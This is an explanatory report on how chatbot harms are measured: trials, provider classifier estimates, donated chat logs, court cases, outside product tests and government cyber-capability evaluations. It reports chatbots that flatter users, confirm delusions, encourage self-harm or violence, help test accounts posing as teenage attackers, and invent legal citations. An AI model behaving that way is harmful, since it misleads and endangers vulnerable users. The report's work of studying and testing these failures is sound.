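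Several trials measured a substitute for the outcome that matters. People who say they are willing to apologise may not do so, and choosing "ambulance" for an imaginary patient is easier than calling one. Cheng and colleagues partly address this problem with letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. After non-sycophantic advice, 75% of the letters apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice. There is also evidence that people act on chatbots' advice. *Tailored to you* cites a study in which people reported following it on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Speed is a substitute too, since some of METR's developers said that the quality of their work differed with and without AI.

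Even a long trial with current models and real outcomes would probably miss rare, severe harm. The average effect can be close to zero even when a few people are badly hurt, and a trial of about 1,000 people may not include any of them. If ChatGPT had caused no serious crises among the 981 people in the four-week trial, the rule of three would still allow a rate of up to 0.3%, or 3.6 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. Researchers also monitor their participants, as Kirk and colleagues did throughout their trials, so someone in difficulty is more likely to get help in a trial than at home alone with a chatbot.

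## What providers find in millions of conversations

The companies that run chatbots have records of millions of conversations, so they can look for harms too rare to show up in a trial. Anthropic and OpenAI have published estimates of how often worrying conversations occur.

### How a provider estimates a rare problem

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so a provider defines the problem it is looking for and uses a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to find conversations that match. The classifier is often a language model. People then label a sample of conversations to check how often the classifier is right, and the provider reports a rate for the problem.

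A classifier's mistakes matter most when the problem is rare. Suppose 1,000 conversations in a million contain the problem, and the classifier correctly flags 90% of those but wrongly flags only 1% of the rest.

| | Problem present | Problem absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier is right about 99% of the conversations, but only 8% of the ones it flags contain the problem. A provider that reported the share of flagged conversations would put the problem's rate at 1.1%, 11 times the true figure. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000 instead of one in 100, more than half its flags would still be wrong.

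The share of flags that are right is the classifier's precision, and the share of real cases it catches is its recall. A provider that knows both can correct the estimate:

true rate = flagged rate × precision ÷ recall

In the example, 1.089% × 8.26% ÷ 90% gives the true rate of 0.1%. Precision is fairly easy to measure, since someone can read a few hundred flagged conversations. Recall is harder to measure because the missed cases are scattered among the unflagged conversations. In the example, about one in 9,900 unflagged conversations is a missed case, so a reviewer could read thousands without finding any.

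In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues used a model to search chat logs for messages in which users expressed violent thoughts. The model flagged 133 messages, and two of the researchers read them all and confirmed 82. Without this check, they would have overstated the number of violent messages by 62%. For suicidal thoughts, they confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged messages.

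### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for "disempowerment", which they define as a person's beliefs becoming less accurate, or their value judgements or actions no longer reflecting their own values.

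The study distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment potential. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary.

| Kind | What happens in the conversation | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude could give the user a false picture of the world, for example by confirming a delusion | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user relies on Claude for moral verdicts, such as whether a partner is a bad person | 1 in 2,100 |
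| Action distortion | The user leaves personal decisions to Claude, or has it write messages that carry them out | 1 in 6,000 |

Each kind of severe case appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. If no conversation fell into more than one category, all three together would make up about 1 in 700. Mild cases were more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each kind.

The researchers first had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discard conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. That left 110,233, or about 7%. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one from "none" to "severe". For reality distortion, the instructions count an AI's failure to correct a mistaken statistic as mild. One of their severe examples is an AI encouraging a user who wants to invest their life savings because they think the moon's phases predict the price of Bitcoin.

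About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, such as a user in an acute crisis. This describes the user's situation and doesn't mean Claude did anything wrong. But disempowerment potential was more common when users were more vulnerable.

Disempowerment potential varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate disempowerment potential, as did roughly 5% of those about health and wellness. The rate was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations.

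The exact rates are uncertain. To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The researchers had deliberately included many severe cases in that sample, so the check is little help in estimating how often Opus rates a harmless conversation as severe. If it did so for 1% of the 110,233 conversations, it would make about 1,100 mistakes, almost as many as the severe cases of reality distortion in the study.

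The first step may also have removed some real cases. In a separate check, Haiku discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have given a moderate or severe rating on at least one scale. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture rather than a precise measurement. The gap between personal and technical topics is so wide that it is probably real, but its size is also uncertain.

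### Potential and actual harm

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user values or does next. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls the patient's medicines and explains the illness. A doctor could do great damage, but whether they do depends on how they behave. Similarly, someone who sends a breakup message written by Claude may regret it, or may be glad to have found the right words.

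The researchers also looked for signs of "actualised" disempowerment, where the potential had become real. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the belief. Signs that users had acted and regretted it appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600. Some had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude, then returned to say things like "it wasn't me".

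These rates probably miss some cases, since many people who regret following a chatbot's advice won't go back and tell it. But the researchers had tested this part of the classifier on only a handful of real examples, so some of the cases it found may be false positives. Anthropic describes the cases as reasonable evidence, but not confirmation, that people had acted on their conversations.

### Users' approval and the rise over time

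Sharma and colleagues ran their classifier on more than 500,000 Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

User approval was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or adopted a moral judgement that wasn't theirs. It stayed above average when they had apparently come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. This fits the trial in which people preferred a sycophantic chatbot, but it is weaker evidence of preference because these users had no other answer to compare.

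The finding matters because companies use people's preferences in training, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers according to what people are likely to prefer. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited disempowering answers, kept the 360 most likely to produce them, and had Claude give 32 answers to each. When they selected the highest-scoring answers, disempowering ones became neither much more nor much less common. So that preference model wasn't making the problem much worse, but training with it alone might not fix the problem either.

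Moderate and severe disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations over the year. It increased sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the rise continued gradually over several months, so the new models can't fully explain it.

Sharma and colleagues could not determine why the percentage of worrying conversations rose. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started rating conversations. Better models could also have raised the percentage without any increase in the number of worrying conversations. Suppose 1,000 people each rate a conversation, of which 50 are worrying and 400 are complaints about failures such as broken code. If a new model cuts those complaints to 100, only 700 ratings remain, and the worrying share rises from 5% to about 7%. A shift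 towards riskier topics doesn't fully explain the rise, because the rate also went up within those topics.

### OpenAI's count of people in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what share of ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress or unusual attachment. The last column applies those rates to ChatGPT's more recent total of 1.2 billion weekly users, assuming the rates have not changed.

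| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 840,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.8 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the numbers can't be added up. OpenAI calls the estimates initial and says they may change materially as its methods improve. It compares the difficulty to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. It doesn't publish the precision or recall of its classifiers, so outsiders can't correct the figures.

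The first two rows count people in distress, whatever the cause. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* points out that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year, and that 12.6% of those aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. With hundreds of millions of users, ChatGPT would receive messages from many people in crisis even if it had never made anyone's mental health worse.

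The 0.15% includes people who tell ChatGPT about a suicide plan, whether they get the number of a crisis line and call it or get a dangerous answer. It excludes anyone who develops a delusion with ChatGPT's encouragement but never writes anything the classifier recognises. The rate could even rise because more people in crisis found the product helpful and turned to it.

Attachment to ChatGPT is more closely tied to the product, since nobody could have it without using ChatGPT. But the figure doesn't show whether those people would otherwise have had more friends or been lonelier.

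Judging the product requires knowing how it responds to people in distress. OpenAI says that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced responses that fell short of its guidelines by an estimated 65% in conversations about suicide and in those about severe mental health symptoms, and by about 80% in those involving emotional reliance on AI. These figures come from real use, but OpenAI doesn't say how common such responses were before the update, so readers can't calculate how many people still receive them.

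OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives before-and-after scores, but only for tests. In the mental health test, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 93%. OpenAI had built the test around cases that its models were handling badly, so the first score doesn't mean that ChatGPT had been failing 73% of distressed users. Clinicians also judged that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another on which answers were undesirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

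Platformer hoped OpenAI would publish new estimates within a year to show whether the changes had made these problems less common, but OpenAI does not appear to have done so.

### Why "rare" and "many people" are both true

In a town where 10,000 people use ChatGPT each week, OpenAI's rates would mean that about 15 have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning and about seven show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Most residents would know none of them. Among 1.2 billion users, the same rates would mean about 1.8 million and 840,000 people. Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, at Claude's rates about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion and about 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user.

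We can't tell from a weekly rate how likely a person is to show signs of suicidal planning over a year. If the same 0.15% of users showed these signs every week, the yearly figure would also be 0.15%. If different users showed them each week, it would be 52 times as high, or 7.8%. The actual figure is somewhere in between, and OpenAI would have to follow users over time to find it.

Even a low rate per conversation adds up for heavy users. At a rate of 1 in 1,300, someone who has five conversations a day, or 1,825 a year, would average 1.4 a year with severe potential for reality distortion. But few people have an average mix of conversations. A user who only asks for help with spreadsheets may never have such a conversation, while someone who asks every night whether their colleagues are plotting against them could have dozens. A person's use of a chatbot is therefore a better guide to their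 own risk than the overall rate.

### What the providers' figures leave out

OpenAI's 0.07% (about 1 in 1,400) and Anthropic's 1 in 1,300 are close, but they don't show which product is safer because they measure different things. OpenAI counted users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, while Anthropic counted conversations in which Claude might have distorted someone's view of reality.

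Both companies chose what to measure and whether to publish it, and outsiders can't read the conversations to check the findings. The machine-learning conference ICML accepted *Who's in Charge?* for 2026, so other researchers have reviewed its methods, but presumably without access to the conversations. The companies deserve some credit for publishing figures that make their products look worse.

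Neither analysis followed users after their conversations or compared them with similar people who didn't use the product, so unlike a randomised trial, neither can show what the product caused. Sharma and colleagues also examined each conversation separately, so they could have missed harm that builds up over months.

Anthropic has since let outside researchers study its data. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. They were free to publish results that Anthropic didn't like. The teams wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the teams saw only the totals. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

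None of the three teams set out to measure harm to users, but the Stanford results show how much the findings depend on what researchers ask. In the Stanford study, more than half of conversations involved people giving Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. In the earlier study, severe action distortion, in which people hand over many of their decisions, occurred in only 1 in 6,000 conversations. These findings are compatible because someone can ask Claude to draft a legal letter and still decide what it should say. In nearly three-quarters of the conversations, people set the direction themselves.

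### Chat logs that users have donated

Independent researchers can read whole conversations if users donate them. Moore and colleagues collected logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them members of a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so the study can't show how common such cases are.

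In these conversations, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in 21% a chatbot presented itself as sentient. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases, but encouraged or enabled it in 10%. They also sometimes encouraged violent thoughts, although the paper gives two different figures for how often, 17% and 33%.

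Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether it came from the user or the chatbot. Researchers can't tell from the logs whether romantic messages keep people talking or whether people who are already absorbed in a conversation are more likely to write and receive them.

Many of these conversations took place with models that providers have since replaced. *DelusionEval* (2026) therefore used 677 conversation histories from 18 users who had reported similar experiences to test how newer chatbots would respond. The newer models still showed behaviours associated with delusional spirals.

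Even a complete log may not reveal that something is wrong, because the user may not realise it. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports of harm, 90 of them from people close to the user. These 90 reports described a loss of insight, the ability to recognise that one might be unwell, more often than users' own reports did, by 38 percentage points. People reporting on someone else may have been describing more severe cases. But a user who has lost insight is also unlikely to tell a chatbot that it has harmed them, or to give it a thumbs-down.

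## Incident reports and product tests by outside groups

Providers can count worrying conversations, but they rarely learn what a user did afterward. Courts, doctors and journalists sometimes find out in individual cases. Consumer groups, campaigners and broadcasters put the same questions to several products so that people can compare them.

### What individual cases establish

Some of the firmest evidence of harm comes from court files. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's lawsuit in New York over an injured knee, his lawyers filed a brief in 2023 citing decisions that neither the airline nor the judge could find. One of the lawyers had used ChatGPT for research, and its output included made-up decisions and quotations from them. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, and the response was yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

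These facts are not in dispute, because the false citations are in the court's files and the lawyers admitted where they came from. The mistake got through because a model can write a citation that looks exactly like a real one for a decision that doesn't exist, and the lawyer had checked it with the same program that produced it. Searching a legal database would have exposed the error within minutes.

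In 2025, doctors at the University of Washington described in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* a 60-year-old man who arrived at hospital believing that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had used sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months, and the bromide had caused paranoia and hallucinations. He said he had made the switch after consulting ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet, but the chatbot's part in the harm is less certain than the harm itself.

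The doctors never saw that conversation, so they couldn't tell what he had asked or whether the answer included a warning. When they asked ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide, with no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the man may have received a correct answer to a question that didn't mention he planned to eat the substitute. Participants in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues often left out important details too.

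The cause of a suicide is much harder to establish. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, over the death of her teenage son. According to Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025), she claims that he killed himself in response to sexual and emotional abuse during an intense relationship with a chatbot. Chat logs can show what the chatbot wrote to him, but not what he would have done without it, and suicide seldom has a single cause. The company promised new protections for minors and suicide-prevention messages, but this was not an admission that the claim was true.

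A lawsuit over the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 also mixes known facts with allegations. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that OpenAI had banned the attacker from ChatGPT for breaking its rules, but that she kept using it through a second account. The company says the violations did not show "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for alerting the police.

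The family of a wounded child alleges much more, including that ChatGPT gave the attacker guidance and that OpenAI had specific knowledge of her plans. A court would have to examine the conversations to decide whether these claims are true. But the attacker's second account already shows a weakness in the safeguard, since banning an account doesn't necessarily keep out the person who used it.

Second-hand accounts need more caution. The Psychiatric Times article collects dozens of cases from academic databases and the press, and describes its evidence as anecdotal. One man came to believe that he was living in a simulation and followed a chatbot's instructions to see less of his friends and family. Other examples come from testers, including a psychiatrist who posed as a desperate 14-year-old. Such tests can expose dangerous answers, but the testers who received them were not in danger themselves.

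The article also gets at least one case wrong. It describes someone "stress testing" the companion app Replika by telling it they intended to kill the Queen. The BBC story it cites, *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*, is about a real crime in which an intruder took a crossbow to Windsor Castle in 2021.

### Why a collection of cases gives no rate

Incident databases collect such cases. The AI Incident Database, a public website, lets anyone submit a news story or other report about harm involving AI. Editors decide whether it qualifies and group reports of the same event, so that 50 articles about one lawsuit count as one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and sort incidents in the news.

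Both depend largely on what journalists publish. A harm has to pass through several stages before it gets that far:

reported cases = people harmed × share of harms that somebody links to AI × share of those that reach the news

Suppose one AI product causes 100 sudden poisonings and another slowly makes 1,000 people lonelier. Somebody connects the harm to AI in half of the poisonings but in only 5% of the loneliness cases, so each product has 50 known cases. If a fifth of those reach the news, each product will have ten entries in the database, although the second harmed ten times as many people.

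The database doesn't record how many people used each product safely, so even a perfect count of harmed people would not give a rate of harm. Reports about a chatbot could double because it became more dangerous, because twice as many people were using it, or because a famous lawsuit made journalists look for similar stories. A little-used app with no entries may be more dangerous than ChatGPT.

One well-documented case proves that a harm can happen, and people can learn from it what to check. After *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer has good reason to look up every citation, whether chatbots invent one in ten or one in 1,000.

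### A test of ten chatbots with would-be attackers

Outside groups can count a chatbot's good answers as well as its bad ones, which an incident database can't do. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN published a test of ten popular chatbots. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the researchers created accounts posing as 13-year-old boys. They tested the chatbots on 18 scenarios in November and December 2025.

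The scenarios included school attacks, political assassinations and bombings. According to Security Management, the researchers added clues such as racist remarks to give a chatbot reason to suspect later requests. They recorded whether the chatbot helped the user, refused, or tried to discourage an attack.

Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in 100% and Meta AI in 97%. Only Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused more than half the time. Claude was the only chatbot that consistently discouraged the user, which it did in 76% of responses. Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases.

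Meta said it had strong protections and "took immediate steps to fix the issue identified", according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. Only repeating the test could show whether the fix worked, preferably with new wording, because a company can block the exact requests in a published report without making the product much safer.

Gizmodo called the findings eyebrow-raising but limited in scope and statistical rigour. Responses within a scenario are probably not independent, because they concern the same imagined attack. If each scenario counts as one test, a chatbot that helped in all 18 could still have a true rate of helping as low as 85%, by the same 95% calculation used for a run of harmless answers. The gap between Perplexity and Meta AI could therefore be chance, but the gap between either of them and Claude is too large to dismiss that way.

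CCDH campaigns against online harm and designed its scenarios to expose failures. The failures are real, but the percentages estimate only how often a chatbot helps someone who has already shown signs of planning violence, which hardly any users do. They don't show that Perplexity is dangerous for everyday uses such as asking about train times.

The percentages also don't show how useful the help would be to an attacker. Some of it, such as a map of a school, may be easy to find with a search engine. They don't show how often each chatbot refuses innocent requests either, so a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score. The test is most useful to a parent, because it suggests how these products might respond to an angry teenager and the results for Claude and My AI show that more frequent refusals are possible.

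### A test of answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC used more ordinary questions in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions based on what audiences had searched for, such as "Who is the Pope?" The researchers did not choose questions to force mistakes, and they began a new chat for each one.

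The broadcasters' journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked at accuracy, sources, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions. For accuracy, a "significant" problem was one that could materially mislead the reader. They found that 45% of answers had a significant problem in at least one of these areas.

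| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant problem with sources |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini looks far worse than the others mainly because it often gave no sources, or named a broadcaster without linking to the story. Someone who wanted to follow links to the original reporting had good reason to avoid it in 2025. All four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of answers, so there was little reason to prefer one over another for correct facts alone.

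Many errors came from old information. Weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each named him as the current Pope in response to at least one broadcaster, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Copilot's answer to a question about bird flu described a vaccine trial as under way, based on an article from 2006. Excluding sourcing issues, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

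The assistants gave readers little warning that an answer might be wrong. They refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, and journalists complained that the answers rarely expressed uncertainty. This may be because training and testing reward a model for guessing when it lacks the answer, an explanation the EBU and BBC cite from OpenAI's researchers.

The broadcasters have a stake in the results because they compete with AI products for readers, and the EBU is pressing regulators to enforce laws on information and media (*Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content*, 2025). Hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism between them, but the journalists still knew they were marking AI answers. Project teams rechecked every significant problem, which should have removed some unfair criticisms. The journalists didn't mark human-written answers in the same way, so we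 don't know how those would have scored.

The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance, given that the rounds had only 362 and 237 answers. The second round used free versions while the first had used some paid ones, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

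The EBU was still citing the October figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The closest thing to a repeat came from a Polish readership-research organisation, which copied the method and got similar results, according to Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026).

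Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested how stable chatbots' answers are by putting the same 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. The chatbots were usually right and resisted well-established falsehoods, but some answers changed from day to day. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several said 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer is 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship.

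### Why similar tests produce such different percentages

A failure rate depends heavily on what the testers count as a failure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% of the same answers contained a factual error. A headline based on the first figure could be much more alarming than one based on the second.

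Difficult questions also raise the error rate. For its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims spreading online. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. Every question concerned a falsehood that had already misled people, so this figure does not measure how often chatbots are wrong in general.

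Testers may also count individual claims instead of whole answers. WashU (2026) describes a study of AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above some search results. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 searches on trending topics in March and April 2026, and 13.7% produced an overview. They checked 98,020 claims from the overviews against the web pages Google cited. About 11% of the claims were not supported by those pages or contradicted them.

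| Test | What the testers counted | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, election questions | Answers with a problem of accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |
| Forum AI, election questions | Answers with a factual error | Nearly 36% |
| EBU and BBC, common news questions | Answers with any significant problem | 45% |
| EBU and BBC, common news questions | Answers with a significant problem of accuracy | 20% |
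| NewsGuard, false claims in the news | Answers that repeated the claim | Over 28% |
| Washington University, trending searches | Claims that the cited pages did not support | 11% |

The last row looks best, but it may not be. The study's figures work out at about 13 claims per overview. If each had an independent 11% chance of failing, the share of overviews with at least one bad claim would be:

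1 − 0.89^13 ≈ 78%

Unsupported claims probably cluster in certain overviews, which would lower the share of overviews that contain one. Some of these claims may also be true, since the researchers checked only whether the cited pages backed them up. But someone who reads a whole overview has a greater than 11% chance of seeing an unsupported claim.

These percentages don't show whether people would do better without AI. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists at the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard's researchers made that comparison by putting 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to chatbots and search engines. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. They were less likely than ordinary search results to leave a falsehood unchallenged, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

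A chatbot that fails on a quarter of such questions may therefore still be better than a list of links, but someone who normally reads a trusted newspaper may gain nothing by switching.

### A standard benchmark

Results from different groups would be easier to compare if everyone used the same test. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium whose members include OpenAI, Google and Harvard, created AILuminate as a shared test. The Hustle's *How to measure AI's risky responses* explains that testers give a model more than 12,000 prompts, written as if by "malicious or vulnerable" users, on subjects such as violent crime and hate speech. The model's grade depends on the percentage of its answers that break the benchmark's rules. Those rules allow a model to give general facts about a poison but not a recipe for it.

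MLCommons compares its safety grades for AI models to safety ratings for cars. In the first results, from December 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models received the second-highest of five grades and OpenAI's GPT-4o received the middle one. No model received the top grade.

MLCommons keeps the test prompts secret because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass without making it safer in general. But this also prevents outsiders from judging whether the prompts are realistic. Readers can judge the questions CCDH and the EBU have published, but developers can also prepare for them.

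The consortium's members also have an interest in how their own products score, which is a reason to look for independent tests as well, though competitors would find it hard to favour one company without the others objecting. A bigger limitation for families is that a single grade covers many kinds of danger. A model that refuses to help criminals could earn a good grade and still respond badly to a lonely teenager. Someone choosing a chatbot for a child would need separate results for self-harm and sexual content.

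### Whether the result applies to the product in front of you

Careful tests take time, and companies keep changing their products. BMJ Future Health (2026) reported in May 2026 on researchers' February 2025 test of health answers from five chatbots. The EBU and BBC took less time to publish their results, but by then the free version of ChatGPT had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Gemini still used the model they had tested, so at publication the results were more current for Gemini than for ChatGPT.

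Old test results can still be useful. If several generations of a product have made the same kind of mistake, as chatbots have with outdated news, it's reasonable to expect the next one to make it too until a new test shows otherwise. Old rankings are less useful, because one update can change the order. The BBC found significant accuracy problems in 46% of Gemini's answers in its first round and 25% in its second, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve.

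Readers also need to check which product the testers used, because a score for one of a company's AI products may not apply to another. Which?, a British consumer group, found that Google's AI Overviews and its Gemini chatbot sometimes differed strikingly in accuracy and quality on the same question, even though both run on versions of Gemini. The overviews did better on law, health and diet, while the chatbot did better on money, consumer rights and travel.

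Most of these tests also use short exchanges. These work well for news questions, which people often ask only once, but poorly for companion apps, because safeguards can weaken in long conversations and a user's attachment can grow over months. The man who thought he was living in a simulation became suspicious only when the chatbot assured him that he could bend reality and fly. A tester who asked the same chatbot one question about simulations might have received a sensible answer and given it the top score.

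## How laboratories and institutes evaluate dangerous capabilities

Consumer groups and broadcasters score the answers that an ordinary user might receive. AI developers and government institutes run formal capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do for someone determined to get the most out of it. Many of these tests cover misuse by other people, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. Testers often look for abilities that the finished product is supposed to withhold.

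Test results help a developer decide whether to release a model and how heavily to protect it. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated safety frameworks, which are plans for managing the risks of more capable models. Most of the commitments in them are voluntary. Developers usually report the tests in a system card, a long document released with the model.

### From a threat to a threshold

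An evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, what they would try to do and where an AI model could help them. For example, a criminal might already have access to part of a company's network and want to use an AI model to take over the rest. Testers who were more worried about someone who couldn't get into the network would need a different test.

Testers can't let a model attack a real company, so they design tasks that stand in for the threat. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) at first relied on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles where the player exploits a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that the public puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defensive monitoring poorly. So AISI began building cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to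 link many steps into one attack.

The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full capability. Testers give it tools, such as a computer loaded with hacking software, and let it try several times. They often switch off its safeguards too, because if the model refused a task, they wouldn't learn whether it could do it.

They also decide how much text the model may read and write, measured in tokens (chunks that are often shorter than a word). A low limit can make a model seem less capable than it is. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of short cyber tasks that the institute limits to 2.5 million tokens each so that it can compare models over time. Within that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

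To score a model, testers need a definition of success and something to compare the model with. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its short tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It uses these times to work out how long a task a model can handle. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. This estimate applies only to similar tasks under the same conditions. Carro and colleagues therefore count the model's exact version, settings, tools and computing budget as part of what a test examines.

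Finally, the developer compares the results with a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 sets out two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. A developer may still release a model that reaches a threshold. Anthropic judged in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and released the public version with safeguards for biology.

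### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company with about 20 computers. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

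In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution. The institute has since tested newer models and built harder ranges.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
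| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The number of complete solutions leaves out partial progress. Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, but it completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was still improving with more tokens when it reached the limit.

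An attacker may need to succeed only once. At a 30% success rate per attempt, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success, and ten give 97%. A real attacker might not get ten attempts, because a failed one can alert the company.

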